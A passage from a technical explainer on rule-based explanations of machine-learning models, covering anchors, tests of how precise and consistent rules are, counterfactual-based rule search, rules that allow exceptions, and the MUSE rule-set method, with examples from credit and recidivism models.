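Holding the history fixed has no effect on the decision, because the lender's model doesn't use it. The search picks one of the other two features and then adds the second, which gives an anchor that covers applicants 1, 4 and 9. The search through recorded decisions gave this applicant the history rule because the people with short histories in that file happened to have missed payments. Here every copy combines a short history with somebody else's payment record, so short histories no longer go with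 missed payments.

With a real model, there are usually too many possible copies of the case to try them all, so the program must choose how many to sample for each candidate rule. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and a play consists of drawing a copy that satisfies the rule, running the model on it and noting whether the prediction stayed the same.

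An algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which rules to sample. It keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. In every round it samples one copy for the rule with the highest estimate and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is at most $\epsilon$ above the first rule's lower limit, and it selects the first rule. With the paper's setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the selected rule's true precision is very probably within 0.1 of the best candidate's. This method uses few model calls on rules that are clearly worse. If the selected rule's interval still contains 0.95, the program keeps sampling until it can tell whether the rule is an anchor.

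Adding the single best condition each time can leave the program stuck with a poor choice, since it can't remove a condition later. The final version therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best rules at each step and extends all of them. Once it has found an anchor, it drops every rule with lower coverage, because adding conditions can't increase a rule's coverage. It returns the anchor with the largest coverage it found. The 2016 version looked for the shortest rule instead. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the standard code for text also does this, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate.

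Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation, but larger models take longer. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) timed the method on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that they used to classify comments as positive or negative. One anchor took 513 seconds on average. Their own version saves half-finished rules from earlier searches. For a new text, it fetches the rule saved for the most similar earlier text, replaces each word in it with the closest match in the new text ("nice" for "best", say) and adds conditions until the precision is high enough. This took 59 seconds. The rules got slightly worse, as their average length rose from 4.3 words to 5.4 and their coverage fell from 10% to 9%. The speedup was smaller on the other models, at 2.9 to 4.6 times for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, and about two times for tree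 ensembles, a small neural network and an image classifier.

*ReasonX* (2026) describes a system that avoids the sampling search by reading its rules off a surrogate decision tree. The system was ten to a hundred times faster than the anchor method, and its rules had higher precision and coverage on average. When the tree's confidence in a case is low, though, the system may return no rule, whereas the anchor search always returns one. In the same comparison, requiring higher precision made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

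### Anchors for income, re-arrest and loans

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 boosted decision trees on each of three datasets. The first model predicts from census records whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The second predicts whether police will re-arrest someone after release from prison, and the third predicts whether a loan on the Lending Club website will turn out badly.

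| Data | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No capital gain or loss, never married | $50,000 or less |
| Income | Lives in the US, married, works more than 45 hours a week | Over $50,000 |
| Re-arrest | No earlier convictions, no prison violations, crime not against property | Not re-arrested |
| Re-arrest | Male, black, 1 to 5 earlier convictions, not married, crime not against property | Re-arrested |
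| Lending | FICO score of 649 or less | Bad loan |
| Lending | FICO score of 649 to 699, loan of $5,400 to $10,000 | Good loan |

Race and sex appear in the second re-arrest rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. An anchor supports this conclusion better than a rule drawn from recorded decisions would. If the model ignored race, changing the race in a person's row would not change any predictions, so the condition would reduce coverage without raising precision, and an exact search would leave it out. Lopardo and colleagues prove this property for text classifiers that work from word counts, but report that the standard code sometimes violates it because it relies on samples.

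Anchors can expose odd behaviour in other kinds of model too. One model, asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph of a dog, answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the model gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Anchors are less helpful when they have very many conditions or none. The income model gave one married man with a high-school education a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to his record reversed the prediction, so his anchor needed nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a LIME explanation may be preferable here. According to the documentation for Alibi, a software package that includes their method, an anchor can have no conditions when one class is much more common than the other. If a lender's model approved 97% of all altered copies,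 the empty rule would pass the 95% test, and an approved applicant would receive a blank explanation.

### How well people could use them

Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated users, programs that apply the explanation of one case to a separate test set. They tried three kinds of model on each of the three datasets. The anchors gave the right prediction for 93% to 99.7% of the people they covered, while LIME's weights, applied to everyone, were right for 66% to 81%. But each anchor covered few people, on average from 1% for a neural network on the re-arrest data to 29% on the lending data. Coverage rises if users see several anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible. For boosted trees on the re-arrest data, ten such anchors covered about half of the test set, compared with 4.8% for a single anchor picked at random.

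The real users were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and re-arrest data, each student first looked through ten predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output for ten new people. They repeated this prediction task after seeing one explanation and again after a second. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. The students also predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about two pictures, before and after seeing an explanation. The LIME explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

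Each cell below gives the percentage of predictions that were right, the percentage of cases for which students made a prediction, and the average number of seconds per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 80 / 30 | 83 / 64 / 36 | 62 / 40 / 19 | 68 / 31 / 14 |
| One from LIME | 68 / 89 / 29 | 98 / 55 / 25 | 58 / 72 / 9 | 76 / 54 / 11 |
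| One anchor | 100 / 43 / 13 | 98 / 25 / 14 | 93 / 32 / 5 | 99 / 27 / 4 |
| Two from LIME | 90 / 79 / 38 | 73 / 63 / 24 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87 / 62 / 11 | 96 / 45 / 19 | – | – |

Students were faster with anchors in every comparison and usually more accurate. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected the opposite but were also more precise with anchors.

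The results favour anchors less clearly if we count correct predictions over all cases, including those that students skipped. After one LIME explanation on the income data, students predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly. After one anchor, they predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. LIME users made more correct predictions in all six comparisons because they answered more often. Anchors are therefore better for someone who loses more from a wrong prediction than from having none. This advantage disappears on the income data with two explanations, where LIME users answered more often and were slightly more accurate.

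The samples are also small. With about 13 students per condition and ten people to judge, the 98% for one anchor on the re-arrest data is based on only about 32 predictions. Small samples may be why LIME's precision on the same data fell from 98% to 73% after a second explanation, which is otherwise hard to understand.

### What the 95% refers to

An anchor's precision is the share of altered copies that keep the original prediction, so it depends on how the program makes the copies. If we tested applicant 1's history rule only on people who really have short histories, instead of pasting a short history into other people's rows, its precision would rise from 50% to 100% with the same rule and model.

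Pasting can produce unrealistic people, such as a 19-year-old with a pensioner's work record. The results from the simulated users are reassuring because the test sets contained real people. Average precision on those sets was above 95% for seven of the nine combinations of model and data, and 94.8% and 93.4% for the other two.

For images, the program divides the picture into patches, keeps the patches in the anchor and covers the rest with another photograph. A network that recognised a beagle continued to do so when parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call these copies "quite unrealistic" and say that the method can't compare explanations across images. They still learn from the copies that the network doesn't need to see legs to predict "beagle". But 95% precision on these copies doesn't guarantee the same precision on ordinary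 photographs of dogs.

The choice matters for text as well. Lopardo and colleagues found that the authors' published code doesn't, by default, substitute similar words as the paper describes. It effectively flips a coin for each word outside the anchor and, on heads, replaces the word with the placeholder "UNK". The resulting sentences are often meaningless, and the procedure has a strange side effect. Imagine a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". A review contains "good" once and "very" $m$ times. If the rule holds only "good" fixed, a copy loses its positive prediction only when the coin removes every "very", so

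$$\text{prec}(\text{"good"}) = 1 - 2^{-m}$$

This is 93.75% for $m = 4$ and about 96.9% for $m = 5$. When the writer adds a fifth "very", the word drops out of the anchor, even though the classifier depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the standard code 100 times on each version of such a review and saw this in most runs.

They also found that anchors for some text classifiers are more like feature attribution than they appear. For a linear model, an exhaustive search would add words in order of their weight in the model multiplied by their rarity in the collection of texts, stopping once precision reaches 95%. The anchor is then the top of a feature ranking. In experiments on three sets of reviews, the overlap between real anchors and this ranking (words in both lists divided by words in either) averaged 0.32 to 0.69. It rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for reviews that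 the model was less sure about. When the model is very confident, many different sets of words reach the required precision, and the code picks among them more or less at random. Neural networks behaved similarly, with the model's sensitivity to each word replacing the weight.

### Exceptions and conflicts

The loan rules allow no exceptions among recorded people, but an anchor may fail on up to 5% of its altered copies, so a recorded case can contradict it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example from a small model that classifies animals. The anchor for a pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins", which predicts "reptile". The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. If a lender used anchors, a customer could therefore raise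 the objection that worried Chen and colleagues, that somebody with the same features got a better result.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that allowing exceptions to a rule can, in theory, make an anchor uninformative. They call an explanation informative if, for some finite sample of cases, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible when we knew only the prediction for $x$. Suppose we know that the model is a decision tree but not how deep it is, and that a rule has a precision of 95%. We can then pick any finite number of other cases and choose a prediction for each. Some very deep tree makes all of those predictions and still gives the rule a precision of exactly 95%, because it can isolate each chosen case in a region too small to affect the percentage. The anchor therefore rules out no pattern of predictions.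 Anchors become informative if the precision is exactly 100% or if the depth of the tree has a known limit.

This result concerns what someone can deduce with certainty. A 95% anchor will still probably hold for a new case drawn at random from the distribution used to calculate the 95%. The loan rules have the same problem, because a rule with no exceptions among 10,000 recorded applicants may have some among future ones.

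Anchors can also contradict one another. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unlikely that two anchors with different predictions would apply to the same case. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the original experiments on the income, re-arrest and lending data with four kinds of model. In all twelve combinations of data and model, they found pairs of anchors that conflict on some possible case. Among pairs with different predictions, the share that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the re-arrest data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the lending data. The neural network on the income data had 3,212 conflicting pairs, or 3.6%.

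Two loan rules can give conflicting decisions only for an applicant who isn't already in the records. For example, an eleventh applicant with two years of history and no missed payments would satisfy both the history rule, which leads to denial, and the rule that everyone with no missed payments is approved.

To check an anchor on real people, an outsider has to find enough who satisfy it. If the anchor covers 1% of people, finding a hundred takes about 10,000 records. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports an earlier finding that explanations of single cases often have to apply to extremely small regions to be accurate, which makes them hard to audit. A program with access to the model's internals can check, without sampling, whether an anchor holds for every possible combination of feature values that satisfies it. When Ignatiev and colleagues did this for boosted trees on five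 datasets, between 3.0% and 99.7% of the anchors failed, depending on the dataset.

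## Whether a rule holds beyond the recorded cases

When a lender tells a customer that it denied all 700 past applicants with the same two features, its files can confirm the statement. But the customer may well take it to mean that the model will always deny people with those features. Read that way, the history rule from the ten-applicant example would be wrong for any new applicant with 3 years of history and no missed payments.

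In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) measured how often rules fail in this way. They call a rule "data consistent" if no recorded case contradicts it, and "globally consistent" only if no possible case does. A possible case is any combination of feature values, even one that no real person has ever had. Rudin and Shaposhnik had used "globally consistent" for agreement with the records, so the phrase means something much stronger in the later paper.

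### Why the wider check is expensive

One counterexample shows that a rule fails, but to show that it never fails, a program has to try every combination of values for the features the rule leaves free. If there are $n$ features with $N$ possible values each, and the rule fixes $k$ of them, there are $N^{n-k}$ combinations. One of Geng and colleagues' datasets has 34 features, and a typical rule for it fixes about 10, which leaves 24 free. With ten values per feature, a computer that ran the model a million times a second would need about 32 billion years to try all $10^{24}$ combinations. Shorter rules take even longer to check because they leave more features free.

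A file of past decisions can't replace this check unless it is practically complete. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) prove that someone with a file of predictions but no access to the model can be certain of a rule only if the file contains every combination of values that the rule covers. If one combination is missing, a different model could match every prediction in the file and still make the opposite prediction for that combination.

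Rules that meet this standard are very long. In a file of 59 animals with 16 features, the shortest had 14 conditions. In a file of 3,196 chess positions with 36 features, the shortest had 31. In a file about cars, the shortest rule for each case averaged about two conditions, but that file contains all 1,728 possible combinations of its six features. An ordinary file does not contain every combination, so anyone who wants a rule that is both short and certain has to examine the model itself.

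### What a counterfactual forces into a rule

Geng and colleagues address this problem with programs that search for counterfactual explanations. Finding a counterfactual explanation is much easier than checking a rule, since the program can stop at the first one it finds. A short theorem, which they call duality, connects the two tasks.

Suppose a denial rule covers a denied applicant and holds for all possible cases. A counterfactual is an altered copy of this applicant that the model approves.

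1. The rule can't cover the copy, because the model denies every case that the rule covers.
2. The copy must therefore fail at least one of the rule's conditions.
3. The applicant meets that condition, so the applicant and the copy have different values for the feature it concerns.
4. The two differ only on features that the counterfactual changed, so this feature is one of them.

The rule must therefore include at least one feature from every counterfactual. This is the set cover problem from the loan rules, except that the rule must now exclude every possible approved case, not just the recorded ones. The idea predates explainable AI, and Mencía and colleagues trace it to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults in systems.

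For applicant 1, lowering card use to 70% or below is enough to get the loan. This counterfactual changes only one feature, so every rule that holds for all possible cases must have a condition on card use. Removing the missed payment instead lowers the score to 1, which also leads to approval, so such a rule also needs a condition on missed payments. The payment-and-card rule has both conditions and, by the scoring formula, never fails, so it is the shortest rule that holds for all possible cases.

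The history rule has neither condition. Both altered copies of applicant 1 still have two years of history, so they satisfy the history rule, yet they get the loan. These counterfactuals, which show that the correct rule needs both conditions, are therefore also counterexamples to the history rule.

When a counterfactual changes several features, a condition on any one of them can exclude it, so the program has to choose which condition to add to the rule. Geng and colleagues give the example of a 50-year-old with 4 accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The program is testing the rule "aged 50 or under, with at least 4 accounts". It finds two approved copies of this person that satisfy the rule, one with 5 accounts and an income of 900, the other with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding the condition "income of 500 or less" excludes both copies. The conditions "at most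 4 accounts" and "debt of at least 10,000" would also exclude both, but only if the program added them together.

### Three search programs

Geng and colleagues built three programs, and the simplest, GeneticRule, doesn't use counterfactuals. It starts with every one-condition rule that the applicant satisfies. In each round it makes new rules by adding random conditions and by mixing the conditions of existing rules, then keeps the 50 best. It tests rules on the recorded cases and on 1,000 randomly generated ones. It ranks rules without known exceptions highest, and among those it ranks shorter rules above longer ones.

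GeneticRuleCF adds a counterfactual search by GeCo, an earlier program from the same group. GeCo keeps the case within the rule's limits and varies everything else. If it finds a counterexample, a case with the opposite prediction, GeneticRuleCF adds conditions on the features that GeCo changed. If GeCo finds nothing, GeneticRuleCF accepts the rule.

GreedyRuleCF drops the random mixing. It takes the shortest rule on its list, runs GeCo, adds conditions that exclude whatever GeCo found, and repeats until GeCo finds nothing. For applicant 1, it would start with an empty rule. GeCo might return the copy without a missed payment, so the program would add "at least one missed payment". GeCo would then return the copy with low card use, so the program would add "card use over 70%". The next search would find nothing.

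All three programs set each threshold at the applicant's own value. Someone with an outside risk estimate of 50 gets the condition "50 or less", even if the model would deny everyone up to 63. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rules narrower than necessary. Rudin and Shaposhnik's program for numerical features relaxes the thresholds as far as the records allow. The resulting rules have more support, but they also cover more unrecorded cases that could be exceptions.

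### How many rules failed

One test used artificial classifiers that were rules, so the right answer was known. There were 1,000 classifiers each with 2, 4, 6 and 8 conditions. The two programs that use GeCo recovered the exact rule every time. For classifiers with six conditions, only 7.8% of anchors and 1.3% of the rules from the set-cover program held for all possible cases. The set-cover program usually returned too few conditions, because it adds a condition only when a recorded person makes it necessary, and few people in a real file fail just one condition out of six.

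The test on real data covered 10,000 cases from each of three datasets and 100 from a fourth. On Adult, the census data about incomes over $50,000, the set-cover rules failed the wider check 97.4% of the time and the anchors about 87% of the time.

These figures count a rule as failing if it has at least one exception among all possible cases, whether it is wrong once in a billion cases or half the time. Anchors are designed for 95% precision on altered copies, so most could fail this check and still meet that target. Set-cover rules are guaranteed only to have no exceptions among the recorded cases. The failure rates show how unsafe it is to assume that either kind of rule always holds, but they don't show how often a customer would meet an exception.

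The programs that use GeCo did much better, though not perfectly.

| Data | Model | Features | GeneticRuleCF rules that failed | GreedyRuleCF rules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Decision tree | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| Credit (card defaults in Taiwan) | Decision tree | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| FICO (loans) | Neural network | 23 | 9% | 1% |
| Yelp (review ratings) | Neural network | 34 | 16% | 23% |

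These rules can fail even though both programs stop only when GeCo finds no counterexample. GeCo is a random search that tries a small part of the possible cases, and it sometimes misses a counterexample on one run and finds it on the next. Geng and colleagues also used GeCo for the final check. A rule fails that check only if GeCo finds an actual combination of values that contradicts it, but a rule that passes may still have a counterexample that GeCo missed. The 97.4% and 87% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

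Plain random testing misses even more exceptions. On the Taiwanese credit data, 37.6% of GeneticRule's rules failed, although the program had tested its candidate rules on 1,000 random cases. Exceptions can be concentrated in a small region that random cases rarely hit, and a counterfactual search is designed to find such regions.

Anchors also tended to be longer than necessary, usually with three or four conditions that could have been dropped without creating an exception, compared with one or two for GeneticRule. Geng and colleagues say in their introduction that 12.4% of GeneticRuleCF's rules had an unnecessary condition, but their detailed results show none on Adult and Credit. An optional clean-up step, which tries removing each condition in turn, may explain the difference. Even without unnecessary conditions, GeneticRuleCF's rules were often one or two conditions longer than the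 shortest rule that would have worked.

Geng and colleagues report that GreedyRuleCF found the shortest rule whenever it found a consistent one, but nothing guarantees this. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a counterexample with nine cases and five yes-or-no features, A to E. If the greedy program starts with B, it ends with conditions on A, B, C and D, although A, C and D are enough. The paper's own program produced rules averaging 2.48 conditions over 35 datasets, compared with a minimum of 2.36, and took less than a second. However, it checks rules only against a sample of cases.

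The extra checking adds little time for simple models. On Adult, GreedyRuleCF was more than twice as fast as both the anchor method and the set-cover program, and GeneticRule was more than six times as fast. On the Taiwanese credit data, all the programs took about the same time. Checking took longer for the neural networks. One GeCo search took about two seconds on the FICO and Yelp data, compared with about a tenth of a second on the other two datasets, and a program may need many searches for one rule. This made GreedyRuleCF slow. GeneticRuleCF ran GeCo 6 times less often on FICO and 35 times less often on Yelp, and its speed remained at least comparable to that of the older methods.

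### Cases that never occur

A lender could reasonably object that many of these cases could never occur. If a program varies every feature freely, it may produce an applicant with five overdue accounts but only three accounts in total. A rule that fails only for such applicants will never fail for a real one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't capture how features depend on one another, and they leave realistic cases to future work. GeCo does accept constraints, for example that anyone who gains a higher degree must also become at least four years older. A lender could use these to exclude some impossible cases, but someone has to think of each constraint. The results for Adult don't separate exceptions that could happen from those that couldn't.

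Unrealistic cases still help show which features a model uses. Suppose a rule for denial holds for all possible cases, but one of its conditions concerns a feature that the model ignores. If we delete that condition, the rule covers some new cases. If we then change the ignored feature in any of these cases to the applicant's value, the original rule covers the changed case, so the model denies it. Since the model ignores that feature, it must deny the unchanged case too. The shorter rule therefore also holds for all possible cases, and the deleted condition was unnecessary. So a rule that holds for all possible cases and has no unnecessary conditions includes only features that the model uses.

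This argument works only if the changed case counts as possible, however strange it looks. In a population where everyone with a short history also has a missed payment and high card use, the history rule would hold for every realistic applicant, even though the lender's model doesn't use history. Only an unrealistic applicant, with a short history and a clean payment record, could be a counterexample to the rule.

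The wider check can also reject rules based on features that a model barely uses. In the variant of the lender's model that adds 0.01 points for each year of history short of 20, the set-cover program still chose the history rule. But an applicant with 3 years of history, no missed payments and low card use would score 0.17 in that model and get the loan, so the history rule fails the wider check.

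The check should therefore depend on the question. A customer who suspects unequal treatment is asking about real people, so the lender can answer from its records. An auditor who wants to know what the model relies on needs the wider check, including the strange cases.

### Allowing some exceptions

A lender could also give up the claim that a rule has no exceptions. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, argue that customers find a rule convincing when it covers many people, and will tolerate a few exceptions. Peng and colleagues call a rule $q$-consistent if at least a share $q$ of the recorded cases it covers have the right class, which means its precision on the records is at least $q$.

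Their standard illustration uses two conditions, an outside risk estimate of 63 or less and an average account age of 48 months or less. They first describe these conditions as a rule without exceptions that covers 594 people, and then as a 0.85-consistent rule that covers 2,000. The same conditions can't cover two different numbers of people in one file, so the example shows only what such a statement would look like.

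The search for the rule with the most support extends the program for exception-free rules. The symbols are the same as before, with $b_p$ marking the chosen conditions and $r_i$ the covered people. Let $a_i$ be 1 if person $i$ has the same class as the applicant and 0 otherwise. The program maximises $\sum_i r_i$ subject to

$$\sum_p b_p\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i,p}=0] + r_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every person } i \text{ in the opposite class,}$$

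$$\sum_p b_p\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i,p}=0] \le M(1-r_i) \ \text{ for every person } i,$$

$$\sum_i (a_i - q)\,r_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_p b_p \le 4.$$

Under the first constraint, a person in the opposite class must either fail a condition or count as covered. The second comes from the strict program but now applies to everyone. The third limits the exceptions. With $q = 0.85$, each covered person in the right class adds 0.15 to the sum and each exception subtracts 0.85, so a rule can have at most 3 exceptions for every 17 covered people in the right class. The last constraint allows at most four conditions.

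Allowing exceptions makes the search much harder. In the strict version, one person in the opposite class is enough to reject a rule, so the program needs a variable $r_i$ only for people in the applicant's class. The relaxed version needs one for everybody and must weigh exceptions against support across the whole file. Even the strict version is slow when searching for the largest support without a time limit, taking 101 seconds for 1,000 people and 1,852 seconds for 10,000. The relaxed version took 2,375 seconds for 1,000 people and didn't finish within two hours for 4,000.

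Peng and colleagues therefore solve many small problems in place of the big one. They call the method weighted column sampling, because each condition is a column in the table of data. It works in four steps:

1. Give each condition a score, equal to the number of people in the applicant's class who meet it minus the number in the opposite class who do.
2. Create 40 small problems, each with 100 random people and a quarter of the conditions that the applicant meets. Conditions with high scores are more likely to get in.
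3. Find the exception-free rule with the most support in each small problem.
4. Test the resulting rules on the whole file and choose one with high support and few enough exceptions.

A rule with no exceptions among 100 people usually has some among 10,000, so the method can find rules that allow some exceptions by solving only the strict version of the problem, which allows none. The tests used the FICO data, with 40 runs for each file size. Each cell in the table gives the average support, precision and time.

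| People in the file | No exceptions, exact search | Exceptions allowed, exact search | Exceptions allowed, column sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 people, 100%, 101 s | 156 people, 85%, 2,375 s | 128 people, 84%, 4 s |
| 4,000 | 26 people, 100%, 558 s | Unfinished after 2 hours | 541 people, 83%, 4 s |
| 10,000 | 22 people, 100%, 1,852 s | Unfinished after 2 hours | 962 people, 77%, 4 s |

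The gain in support is very large, but column sampling doesn't keep to the 85% target. On the full file, nearly a quarter of the people covered were exceptions. *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), a later version of the work, reports that increasing the size of the small problems raises precision but makes them take longer to solve.

The strict rules look worse here than in Rudin and Shaposhnik's tests, where rules built from yes-or-no conditions had an average support of 778. Part of the gap arises because Peng and colleagues use a type of average that gives less weight to very large values. A bigger reason is probably that, according to the 2025 version, each person's class in the FICO data is whether they repaid, not what a model predicted. A model gives two people with identical records the same prediction, but one may repay and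 the other may not. Rules without exceptions are therefore harder to find for repayment than for a model's decisions, so these results exaggerate the need to relax the rules.

A rule's precision also means little unless the reader knows how common each class is. The 2025 version repeated the test on 30,000 card customers in Taiwan, of whom 78% belong to one class. On samples of 3,000 or more, column sampling gave rules with an average precision between 62% and 70%. For a customer in the larger class, a rule with 70% precision is worse than a rule with no conditions, which would be right 78% of the time.

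The duality theorem also no longer holds when rules can have exceptions, because a counterfactual can be one of them. With $q = 0.8$, the best rule for applicant 1 is "at least one missed payment", whose only exception is applicant 5. This relaxed rule drops the condition on card use, even though applicant 1 could get the loan by lowering card use.

### Estimating the exception rate for new cases

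Most lenders don't need a rule to hold for every possible applicant, but they should know how often it will fail for the next ones. Suppose a rule covers $n$ recorded cases and has no exceptions. If the true exception rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a rule that covers 594 cases, the limit is about 0.5%, so at most about one new case in 200 should be an exception. The limit rises quickly when a rule covers fewer cases. A tenth of Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules for numerical features covered 29 people or fewer, so their limits are about 10% or higher. The history rule covered four people, so its limit is 53%.

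This calculation is valid only if the lender chose the rule before looking at the cases. If the model denied half of the applicants in a file, and a condition unrelated to its decisions covers ten of those applicants, the chance that it denied all ten is 1 in 1,024. A program that tries 10,000 such conditions and keeps those that predict denial without exception will keep about ten by chance, and each will be wrong for about half of the new people it covers.

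Peng and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. The strict rules they found in samples of 1,000 people had an average support of 30, so the formula would put the exception rate below about 10%. When they tested these rules on the full file of about 10,000 people, the precision was 79%, an exception rate of 21%. The full file includes the sample itself, so the rate among people outside the sample was higher, roughly 23%.

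The relaxed rules lost much less. Exact search with exceptions allowed gave 85% precision on the samples and 78% on the full file, and column sampling went from 84% to 79%. On the full file, then, the rules that had looked perfect were hardly more precise than the rules with known exceptions, and they covered 322 people on average, compared with 1,543 for the exact search and 1,266 for column sampling. This is a better argument for relaxed rules than the claim that customers will tolerate exceptions. (Column sampling had some help, because its scores for the conditions used counts from the full file.)

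If a lender fixes the list of candidate rules in advance, it can allow for the search by dividing the 5% by the number of rules the program could have returned. With ten million candidates, the limit for a rule that covers 594 people rises from 0.5% to about 3.2%, which is still useful. For a rule that covers 29 people, it rises from 10% to 48%.

The lender can get a tighter limit on the exception rate by searching for rules in one part of its file and counting exceptions in the other. The limit of $3/n$ then applies, where $n$ is the number of fresh cases that the rule covers. If 300 fresh applicants satisfy the rule and none is an exception, the exception rate is probably below 1%. When the rule summarises a model's predictions, the test is quick, because the lender only has to run the model on the fresh cases and needn't wait two years to see who repays. But if the lender tests thousands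 of rules on the same fresh cases and keeps only those with no exceptions, it is again likely to keep some that had none only by chance.

Even a rule that passes a test on new data is reliable only for applicants who resemble those in the test. Peng and colleagues assume this resemblance in the 2025 version of their work, and warn that changes in customers' behaviour could make rules less reliable. The test result also applies only to the model tested, so a lender that retrains its model has to repeat the test and any check on all possible cases.

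## Rule sets that describe a whole model

A rule that explains a single decision is little help to an auditor who has to approve the whole model, or to a doctor deciding when to rely on a diagnostic program. Both want to know how the model treats all cases. Collecting the rules for every decision wouldn't give them a readable answer, because 10,000 loan applicants could produce thousands of different rules. A rule set is a short list of rules that together cover all or nearly all cases.

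A single rule can avoid exceptions by leaving out the cases where it would fail. A rule set has to classify those cases too, and if it is short, some of its classifications will usually differ from the model's. It is therefore a surrogate for the model, and its fidelity matters in a way that it doesn't for a single rule.

For a very simple model, a rule set can be short and free of errors. This one describes the lender from the ten-applicant example:

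- If card use is over 70%: denied with at least one missed payment, approved with none.
- If card use is 70% or below: denied with at least two missed payments, approved with one or none.

These four rules agree with the scoring formula for every possible applicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match the model on every input, as these rules do, from the more common kind, which only have to match it on a finite set of cases.

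### Two-level decision sets

The layout of the lender's rule set comes from MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. They call it a two-level decision set. The outer conditions pick out a subgroup, and the inner rules describe how the model behaves within it. Formally, the set is a list of triples

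$$R = \{(q_1, s_1, c_1), \ldots, (q_M, s_M, c_M)\}$$

where $q_i$ is the outer condition, $s_i$ the inner condition and $c_i$ the class. The lender's first rule has $q$ = "card use over 70%", $s$ = "at least one missed payment" and $c$ = "denied".

The rules in MUSE have no order. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), which describes a forerunner of MUSE, justifies this by pointing out that in an ordered list joined by "else if", nobody can understand the tenth rule without checking that the first nine don't apply. The drawback is that a case may satisfy two rules with different classes, or no rule at all. When two rules conflict, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the model more often, and when no rule applies, it uses the class that the model most often gives to such cases.

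To choose a rule set, MUSE adds up five quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | Lender's rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Cases that satisfy a rule but received a different prediction | 0 |
| Conditions | All conditions, with the outer ones counted again for each inner rule | 8 |
| Feature overlap | Features that appear in both outer and inner conditions | 0 |
| Rule overlap | Extra rules that apply to a case already covered by one | 0 |
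| Cover | Cases that satisfy at least one rule | 10 |

Leaving out some constants, the program maximises

$$\lambda_4\,\text{cover} - \lambda_5\,\text{disagreement} - \lambda_1\,\text{conditions} - \lambda_2\,\text{feature overlap} - \lambda_3\,\text{rule overlap}$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. In the published tests, a set could have at most 20 rules and five subgroups, with no more than seven conditions in any outer or inner part. Disagreement counts only the cases that a rule covers, so an empty set would have none. The reward for cover stops the program from choosing it.

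The candidate conditions come from apriori, a standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations in a database. It first keeps every single condition that at least 1% of cases meet, such as "smokes" or "aged 50 or over". It then joins these into pairs, keeps the pairs that still reach 1%, and repeats the process with larger combinations. Adding a condition to a combination never increases the number of cases that meet it, so the algorithm saves a lot of work by skipping every combination that contains a rare condition. The 1% threshold also means that no condition in the rule set can single out a group smaller than 1% of the data.

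If the user names features of interest, MUSE builds the outer conditions only from those. A doctor can ask how a model for diagnosing depression classifies people who smoke and don't exercise, and get a rule set whose outer conditions use only smoking and exercise.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard. Even if cover were the only goal, the program would have to choose the 20 rules that together cover the most cases, a problem closely related to set cover. With 100 candidate combinations for each level and two classes, there are 20,000 possible rules and about $4 \times 10^{67}$ ways to pick 20 of them. MUSE instead uses local search, which starts with the best single rule and then deletes or swaps rules as long as the total improves noticeably.

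Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result scores at least about a fifth of the maximum. This guarantee is weak because the full score includes very large constants, left out of the formula above, that keep every term from going negative, as the proof requires. With equal weights and 100 candidate combinations for each level, an empty rule set would score over 99.9% of the maximum. The tests on real data are therefore better evidence that the method works.

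### How well MUSE did

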